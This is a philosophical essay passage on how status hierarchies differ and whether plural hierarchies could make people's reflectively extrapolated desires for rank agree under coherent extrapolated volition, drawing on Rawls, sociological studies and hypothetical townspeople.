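### Clear and blurred hierarchies

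How much harm merging does depends partly on the shape of the hierarchies involved. Accominotti, Lynn and Sauder (2022), in *The Architecture of Status Hierarchies*, describe three ways in which hierarchies differ:

- A *vertical* hierarchy has many fine levels, while a flatter one may have only two, such as members and non-members of an academy.
- In a *clear* hierarchy, everyone can tell who is above whom and by how much. In a blurred one, this is uncertain.
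- In a *rigid* hierarchy, people keep their places for a long time. In a fluid one, they move up and down, or the standard itself changes.

They argue that more vertical, clearer and more rigid hierarchies widen the gap in money and opportunities between top and bottom, even if nobody's rank changes.

American law schools are an example of a hierarchy that became more vertical. People used to recognise a small elite and a large group of other schools. Then the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to publish a detailed ranking. Students, employers and donors started paying attention to small differences, although the schools themselves had not changed. The gap in resources between top and bottom schools grew, and administrators spent more on improving their schools' positions. For a school in the middle, the rankings also ended a comfortable tie with many others.

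Accominotti and Daniel Tadmon tested the effect of clarity in an experiment. Participants read performance reviews of three employees and divided a bonus among them. Some saw only the written reviews, others also saw a verbal rating of each employee, and a third group saw the rating as a number. Although the employees' performance was the same across the groups, inequality in the bonuses, measured by the Gini coefficient, was 20 per cent higher with the verbal rating than with the written review alone, and rose by another 10 per cent with the numerical rating.

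Schools and employers often produce such rankings. In *The Making of Meritocratic Status Orders*, Accominotti and Sauder (2026) call rankings based on assessments of people's merit "merit orders". They argue that separate bodies of research on culture, the economy, organisations and education all describe the consequences of creating merit orders.

Having several hierarchies can make each one less clear. Someone may rank high in education and low in occupation, and a university may be better at football than at physics. Having several judges can have a similar effect. Many organisations rank American business schools, while one ranking dominates among law schools, and business schools feel much freer than law schools to present themselves in a favourable light. Accominotti, Lynn and Sauder quote Ridgeway's hope that "multiple, cross-cutting status distinctions" would lower overall inequality.

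A blurred hierarchy makes rank matter less for pay and opportunities, so people lose less by having a low rank. This benefit is different from giving more people a high rank. Those who want everyone to know they are on top would be worse off, because blurring makes their position harder to see.

Satisfying everyone's desire for high rank also depends on different people ranking high in different hierarchies. If the richest people are also the best educated and most respected, the rankings agree and the overall order becomes clearer. People then have more reason to treat wealth as a sign of ability, which helps the wealthy rise on other scales too. The process could also reverse, since a few respected people without money would make wealth a less reliable sign of ability.

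### Private standards and online audiences

People can resist merging by ceasing to care about scales they do badly on, much as Dunning's students adjusted their standards after failing a test. This can protect their opinion of themselves even if everyone else keeps the old standard.

Private standards do less to change how others treat people. A janitor may decide that income is unimportant, but his bank will still ask about it. Surveys also show little sign that people at the bottom rank occupations in their own favour. Lower-status groups do place low-ranked jobs slightly higher than other people do, but Nakao attributes this to weaker agreement within those groups, which pushes average ratings towards the middle, rather than to a self-serving view. By contrast, earlier research that Lynn and colleagues discuss found that educated people tended to follow a simple, self-flattering rule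 that good jobs require higher education. The private standards that become public may therefore be those of people who already rank highly.

A subculture, such as Gwern's programmers, satisfies the desire for rank better than a private standard does because its members reward one another. Outsiders may know nothing about the ranking, so they have no opinion of it that could hurt the members.

The internet makes such groups easier to find, but also easier to enter. As Noahpinion recounts, Marx worries that outsiders can now copy any subculture's style at once, so originality brings less reward. In his account, trends pass before they can develop, and the remaining signs of status are money and numbers such as follower counts. This is an interpretation of recent culture rather than a measurement, and people may still care more about the opinion of a few experts than about a large audience.

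Follower counts can form a powerful hierarchy because they are public and exact, and they put a cellist and a cook on the same scale. A cellist with 800 followers may be the most admired player among people who know the instrument, and she may be content with that if she seldom looks at her follower count. But if concert organisers start to book musicians by follower count, she will have to compete for followers whether or not she values them.

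## Whether plural hierarchies would make extrapolated values agree

If billions of people still wanted to be first after long reflection, a powerful AI that followed Yudkowsky's CEV, and so acted on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, could not satisfy them all. A defender of plural hierarchies could answer that people can all have what they want if they seek high places on different scales. The full argument runs as follows:

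1. After reflection, people still want high rank.
2. What they want is high rank on some scale they value, whichever it is.
3. There are enough such scales, and enough people esteem each of them.
4. People's satisfaction with their places does not rest on errors that reflection would remove.
5. People would accept this arrangement even over one that favoured them more.
6. Therefore, people's extrapolated wishes about rank agree.

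The first four premises would show at most that everyone's desires can all be satisfied at once, but agreement requires more. Mira might be content in a town with many clubs but prefer a town where everyone admired her above all others. If Tom has the same preference about himself, they prefer different towns, even though the one with many clubs would satisfy them both. The argument therefore needs premise 5.

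Premise 1 may be false. Some people expect reflection to remove the desire for rank, as it might remove other habits of mind left by evolution. If they are right, plural hierarchies have no conflict over rank to solve, but the case is harder if the desire survives.

### Would people settle for another scale?

Suppose Mira and Tom each want to be the best slow chess player in town. Both understand that at most one of them can be, but Mira can still want to win. Recognizing the conflict tells her only that Tom will be disappointed if she succeeds, which she already knew. Her case counts against one participant's view, in an online discussion of CEV, that extrapolated people would recognize such conflicts and settle on some compromise.

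Yudkowsky's Fred would ask for the other box once he knew where the diamond was. Mira's case is different because winning would still give her exactly what she wants.

She might change her mind for other reasons. She may care about Tom's disappointment, or she may have wanted the title only for the esteem it brings, which she could also get at blitz. She may also learn that she is going to lose. That would give her a reason to wish she wanted something else, but it would not make the title less attractive to her. In a town of 1,000 people who all want to be first, all but one would learn on reflection that they were going to lose.

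Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, gives an argument that might seem to close this gap. He imagines people choosing the principles of their society in an *original position*, where they know general facts about societies but not their own talents, values or place. If status depended on a person's share of wealth, each person's gain in status would be someone else's loss. This would set people at odds over their self-respect, which Rawls considers perhaps the most important good. He concludes that they would rather base status on equal basic liberties, which everyone can have.

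This works because nobody in the original position knows who would rank highest. Under CEV, people would know more, so the winner would know she was the winner. To reach Rawls's result, reflection would also have to make her fairer. It might, since CEV is based on what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were, and many people wish to be fair. But then she would accept the result because of her sense of fairness, not because she had discovered that two people can't both be first.

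People can also discover on reflection that a desire was vaguer than it seemed. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), a mathematical study of how people refine their values, describes an arborist and a baker who are dividing fruit and think that whatever one gains, the other must lose. Once they distinguish the fruit's parts, the arborist takes the seeds, the baker takes the rind, and both are better off. Mira and Tom might likewise find that she mostly wants other players to study her attacks, while he wants the trophy.

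Thinking more carefully about desires can also reveal a conflict. Two violinists may agree that they want an excellent orchestra until each realises that he means one that he leads. Refining desires therefore helps only where people turn out to want different things.

Some people also keep wanting more after they reach the top of a scale they value. *Warding off the Evil Eye* (Pearson 2023) retells Plutarch's account of the Athenian general Alcibiades, who had already won fame as a champion chariot racer. When his rival Nicias negotiated a peace with Sparta in 421 BC and Greeks began to call it the Peace of Nicias, Alcibiades was so envious that he set out to wreck it. If high rank on any one scale could have satisfied him, chariot racing should have been enough. He might have outgrown his envy if he had reflected longer, but premise 2 requires that nearly everyone like him would.

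### Being appreciated and ranking highly

Rawls is more optimistic that there are enough groups for everyone. He thinks people can keep their self-respect only if others appreciate what they do. Under his *Aristotelian Principle*, people enjoy using their trained abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. What counts as complex depends on the person, so a village choir can support its members' self-respect even if a conservatory would reject them all. Rawls thinks it is normally enough for each person to belong to at least one group that values their efforts.

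That makes premise 3 easy to satisfy if people want esteem, but much harder if they want rank. A choir of twenty can appreciate all its singers, but only two can be in its top tenth. More groups would help, but less so when the same people do well in many of them, as the earlier calculation showed.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum connects this variety of groups with envy. Protasi, in *Envy as a Civic Emotion*, discusses her example of a school reunion at which only money counts. There will be plenty of hostile envy because the former classmates have very unequal amounts of money. In a society that valued many kinds of achievement, there would be "no linear ranking", and people could be proud of very different lives.

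Protasi doubts that better values are enough, because people want money partly for the other achievements it makes possible. In the United States, for instance, access to education and the arts depends heavily on money. A girl whose parents cannot pay for piano lessons is unlikely to become the town's best pianist, however much the town admires music. Reflection alone would not get her lessons, but reflective people might agree to pay for them. If they did, talent would matter more and money less, but talented people could still be ahead in several domains at once.

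### Contentment that depends on not looking

Premise 4 raises the question of what people would feel if they saw their position clearly. Rawls thinks separate associations make inequality less painful partly by making it less visible. People compare themselves mainly with members of their own group or similar groups, and with those whose positions matter to their ambitions. A society with many associations thus divides into what he calls "noncomparing groups". Ruth, the town's best gardener, may go months without thinking about how much richer the surgeons are.

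A caste system can have the same effect, as Rawls recognizes, because people compare themselves only with others of their caste and believe that nature or providence gave everyone their station. He rejects this remedy for envy because a just society may not rely on false beliefs. Its members must be able to know the general facts about it and still accept its principles. By that standard, Ruth's contentment is sound if she knows what surgeons earn and doesn't mind, but not if she doesn't mind only because she believes nobody could have arranged the town differently.

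Several critics doubt that people can or should avoid comparing themselves with others. Pearson calls Rawls's picture of isolated groups that do not compare themselves "highly unrealistic". He also agrees with Aristotle that people mostly envy their near-equals. If so, dividing society into groups may stop Ruth from comparing herself with the surgeons but still leave her among the other good gardeners, the people she is most likely to envy. Protasi also notes that envy is common among friends and siblings.

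*Envy, facts and justice* (Tomlin 2008) criticises Rawls for excluding envy from the original position. According to Pearson's summary, Tomlin thinks no society can get rid of people's envy of those in better-off groups, so those who choose its principles should take that envy into account. If this is right, we should also expect Ruth to notice the surgeons eventually.

People may also learn something by comparing themselves with those who rank higher. If Ruth never looks at the surgeons, she may not notice that their children get most of the university places. Archer, Thomas and Engelen, in *The Politics of Envy*, argue that envy of the rich can help people recognise injustice. *Rawls and the Forgotten Figure of the Most Advantaged* (2013) defends limits on the wealth of the richest citizens even when they bring nobody else an economic gain. Such limits would help keep inequality at a level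 that still benefits everyone, protect civic liberty from the very rich, and partly make up for unequal chances in education and politics. On this view, any envy behind such a policy is reasonable.

CEV would give Ruth knowledge of other people's advantages, but she might not dwell on them or care about them more than before. The experiments on local rank give this some support, since students who knew both their local and wider ranks still reacted more to the local one. But participants in a related experiment thought the wider comparison was more useful, and on reflection such people might regard their pleasure in a local victory as a mistake.

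Whether satisfaction would survive reflection therefore depends on where it comes from. Ruth might be content for any of these reasons:

| Why Ruth is content | What further knowledge would do |
|---|---|
| She thinks her garden is the best in the country because she has never seen any others | Show her that she is wrong |
| She decided that gardening matters more than chess after losing at chess | Perhaps weaken her belief, since she adopted it to protect her pride |
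| She knows how good other gardeners and chess players are, and cares most about gardening in her own town | Leave her contentment as it is |

The middle case is less damaging than it looks. A person can come to love an activity because she is good at it, even though Dunning's experiments found that people also adjust their standards to flatter themselves. Rawls sees nothing wrong with fitting a plan of life to one's abilities and circumstances. He says that people with no musical ability do not try to be musicians and feel no shame about it, provided they can find satisfying company in other activities.

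Ruth can therefore believe that gardening is the right pursuit for her without being mistaken. Self-interest is more likely to distort the belief that gardening is more important than chess. A some-scale desire requires only that she value gardening, so she can keep it even if she stops believing gardening matters more. Friedman's student actors and politicians would lose more, because they could not all keep believing they were the most important people at Harvard if they learned how much the others contributed.

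### When people agree about what is admirable

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but plural hierarchies work because people value different things. If reflection led everyone to the same view of what is admirable, the many hierarchies would nearly merge into one. The reflection meant to produce agreement would then remove the variety that lets different people rank highly in different hierarchies.

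The earlier model of correlated domains shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each of 22 circles of judges ranks the whole town by its own standard. The table shows how the number of residents in the top tenth of at least one ranking would change as the standards grew more alike.

| Correlation between any two circles' rankings | Residents in at least one top tenth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
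| 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 24% |
| 1 | 10% |

People disagree about whether reflection would make everyone's values agree. In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an online essay about what a powerful AI should aim for, one participant denies that all human values would converge on a single point. Another answers that some disagreements rest on false beliefs. He thinks a Catholic would give up Catholicism after enough reflection, and so might come to agree with a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and suffering.

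The same discussion lists other reasons to expect agreement, including the similarity of human brains and how far moral views have already converged. It adds that people's non-moral preferences are mostly about how their own lives go, so others can often accept the differences. Desires for rank are an exception, because Mira's wish about her own place in the club is also a wish about Tom's.

Other writers expect less convergence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has one hidden goal for an AI to discover. It argues that people instead have the detailed and particular morality of their own culture. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. If values do converge less, many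 different status scales would survive reflection, but people's extrapolated wishes would also agree about fewer other things, which would leave CEV with less to act on.

A defender of plurality can reply that people might agree on many kinds of excellence but disagree about how to trade them off. Everyone in town could admire both fine gardens and fine cello playing, yet disagree about whether the best gardener has achieved more than the best cellist. In his later work, Rawls expected such disagreements because of what he called the *burdens of judgement*. Pearson explains that these include ambiguous evidence, vague concepts, and differences in experience that lead people to weigh the same values differently.

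Agreement on a long list of excellences would even help. If chess players came to appreciate gardens, Ruth would have more admirers and would still be the best gardener. The danger is that people would also agree on how much each excellence matters, especially if they put a few achievements far above the rest. If the whole town came to think that medicine mattered a hundred times as much as gardening, Ruth might no longer care about being the best gardener.

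Reflection might reduce some of the burdens of judgement, though. People who knew more would have less ambiguous evidence. If they had also "grown up farther together", as Yudkowsky puts it, they would have more experiences in common, and their weightings might move closer. The reply is strongest if some differences in weighting are not mistakes, so that no amount of learning would remove them.

Rawls gives a reason to think that people would keep such differences. He argues that citizens need to agree on principles of justice to settle conflicting claims, but not on what makes a life good. He thinks it rational for them to want different plans of life, because nobody can develop every human talent, and people benefit from one another's abilities and enjoy what others do. Ruth can enjoy living in a town with a good cellist without learning the cello herself.

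But people can want others to do different things without admiring those things equally. A hospital needs both surgeons and porters, and its whole staff may agree that surgeons rank higher. Rawls answers that citizens should avoid judging the relative value of one another's ways of life, at least when they decide questions of justice. This keeps a shared ranking out of politics, but people can still hold one privately, and someone who wants high rank will care about their private rankings too.

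### People who would do better under another arrangement

Suppose Ana is the richest, most powerful and most admired person in town. She would probably lose some of that standing if there were more domains of esteem and stricter boundaries between spheres, and reflection would show her how much. In the online discussion of CEV, one participant concluded that CEV would be terrible for people who now have high status, at least compared with an AI that did not treat people equally. Another found it implausible that the loss would outweigh benefits such as a life without death and a far deeper understanding of the world.

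The two participants were partly making different comparisons. Ana may well prefer a rich, plural future to her position today, but she may still prefer an equally rich future with herself at the top. Under premise 5, she would accept plurality even if she could have that future instead. Some people might prefer even their present position to a plural future. One example is a dictator who keeps his country closed and poor because he would lose power if he opened it.

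One suggestion in that discussion was to preserve the existing ranking wherever people's wishes concern rank, and to fulfil everyone's other wishes as far as possible. This would give Ana a reason to cooperate, but Lena, who ranks last in everything, would have a reason to object. Lena might still agree because Ana could otherwise block the whole project, but she would then be yielding to the power Ana already has.

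Plurality could still be nearly everyone's second choice. Suppose each of 1,000 residents values leading the town at 100, having a good place in a plural town at 10, and living in a town that somebody else leads at 0. Each resident would most like to lead. But if the choice is between a plural town and a town led by a given resident, the other 999 choose the plural town.

They would also prefer a plural town to drawing lots for the leadership. A one in 1,000 chance of 100 is worth 0.1 on average, compared with 10 in the plural town. With three residents, the lottery would be worth about 33 each, and all three would choose it. The case for plurality as a compromise therefore grows stronger as more people compete for the same place.

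The numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that the plural town has a good place for everybody. They also don't cover the case of someone who knows she would win. If reflection showed Ana that she would lead the town unless the others chose plurality, she would face no lottery, and plurality would mean giving up 90. Her 999 neighbours could outvote her, but coherence in Yudkowsky's sense also depends on how strongly people disagree, and her objection might be very strong.

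### Wei Dai on moral parliaments and "measure"

In 2026, the computer engineer Wei Dai made two suggestions about how reflective people might treat their own desire for status. One uses a *moral parliament*, in which representatives of a person's values bargain over what the person should do. Wei Dai thinks the desire for rank should have some representatives too, and that they should get their way sometimes, when it does not hurt the person's other values much.

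Such a parliament might let Mira train hard to beat Tom but stop her from spoiling his preparation. It makes premise 5 more plausible, because someone whose desire for rank has only a few seats may accept a lower place for the sake of fairness or friendship. But it does not reconcile Mira with Tom, because the bargaining takes place inside each person and their desires for rank are still for the same first place.

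Wei Dai's other suggestion is that contests for status may not be zero-sum, because some people may have more *measure* than others. Measure is, roughly, how much a person's experience counts in the total of everything that exists. If the world were a computer simulation, for example, a person who ran on more hardware might have more of it. Suppose Mira has a measure of 2 and Tom a measure of 1, and the winner of their match gains 10 while the loser loses 10. The weighted total is

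2 × 10 − 1 × 10 = +10 if Mira wins

1 × 10 − 2 × 10 = −10 if Tom wins

People who suspected that they had high measure would then have a reason to let their desire for status win more often.

One reader found it odd that two people in the same conversation could have different measures. Even if someone had simulated a famous man a thousand times more often than anyone else, that reader argued, each simulation might contain other people just as real as he was. Another reader doubted that different people's gains could be added into a shared total. He thought a simpler explanation was that people have different ideas of what raises their status, so one person can gain more than another loses.

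Both sides of a contest can also use the argument. One reader imagined that Alice and Bob are the only two people in the world, one with 95 per cent of the measure and the other with 5. Alice reasons that she is probably the one with 95 per cent, since that person's experience makes up more of what exists, and concludes that she may steal Bob's pie. But Bob can reason the same way and conclude that he may steal hers.

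Even if Mira did have more measure, her desire would still be incompatible with Tom's. Their match would still be what Drissen calls win-lose in *Positional Competition*. Measure could give an impartial observer a reason to hope that Mira wins, but if she did, Tom would still have lost a match he wanted to win.

### A shared wish for a plural society

People who cannot agree about who should be first might still agree that their society should have many ways to rank highly. That wish describes the same kind of world whoever holds it, unlike the wish to be first. Bystanders can also endorse it without knowing whose wish it is, which they could not do with Dennis's claim to own the world.

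Many people would have reasons to wish for a plural society. Some would expect to lose in a single hierarchy, and others would think a plural society fairer. Those who don't care about rank might enjoy the variety, as Rawls suggests. People's extrapolated wishes for a plural society could therefore agree even though their wishes for first place did not.

They might agree only in general terms, though. Ruth wants a plural town where people take gardening seriously, and Mira wants one where they take chess seriously. If the town can afford a greenhouse or a chess hall but not both, their wishes conflict again. Bourdieu's account of how people compete over which advantages should count suggests such disputes would be common.

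Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to rule out a future than to choose one, and that suits this case. The residents could agree to prevent any one person or ranking from dominating the town long before they agreed on which clubs, prizes and buildings it should have. An AI that acted only on this agreement would stop a single hierarchy from taking over and leave the residents to create the rest themselves.

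Ana could share the wish for a plural town and still want to be its leading citizen, without contradiction. Similarly, Mira wants to beat Tom, but she also wants an impartial arbiter who will let Tom win if he plays better. Tom wants the same arbiter, but he wants to beat Mira. The club can provide the arbiter they both want, but at most one of them can win.
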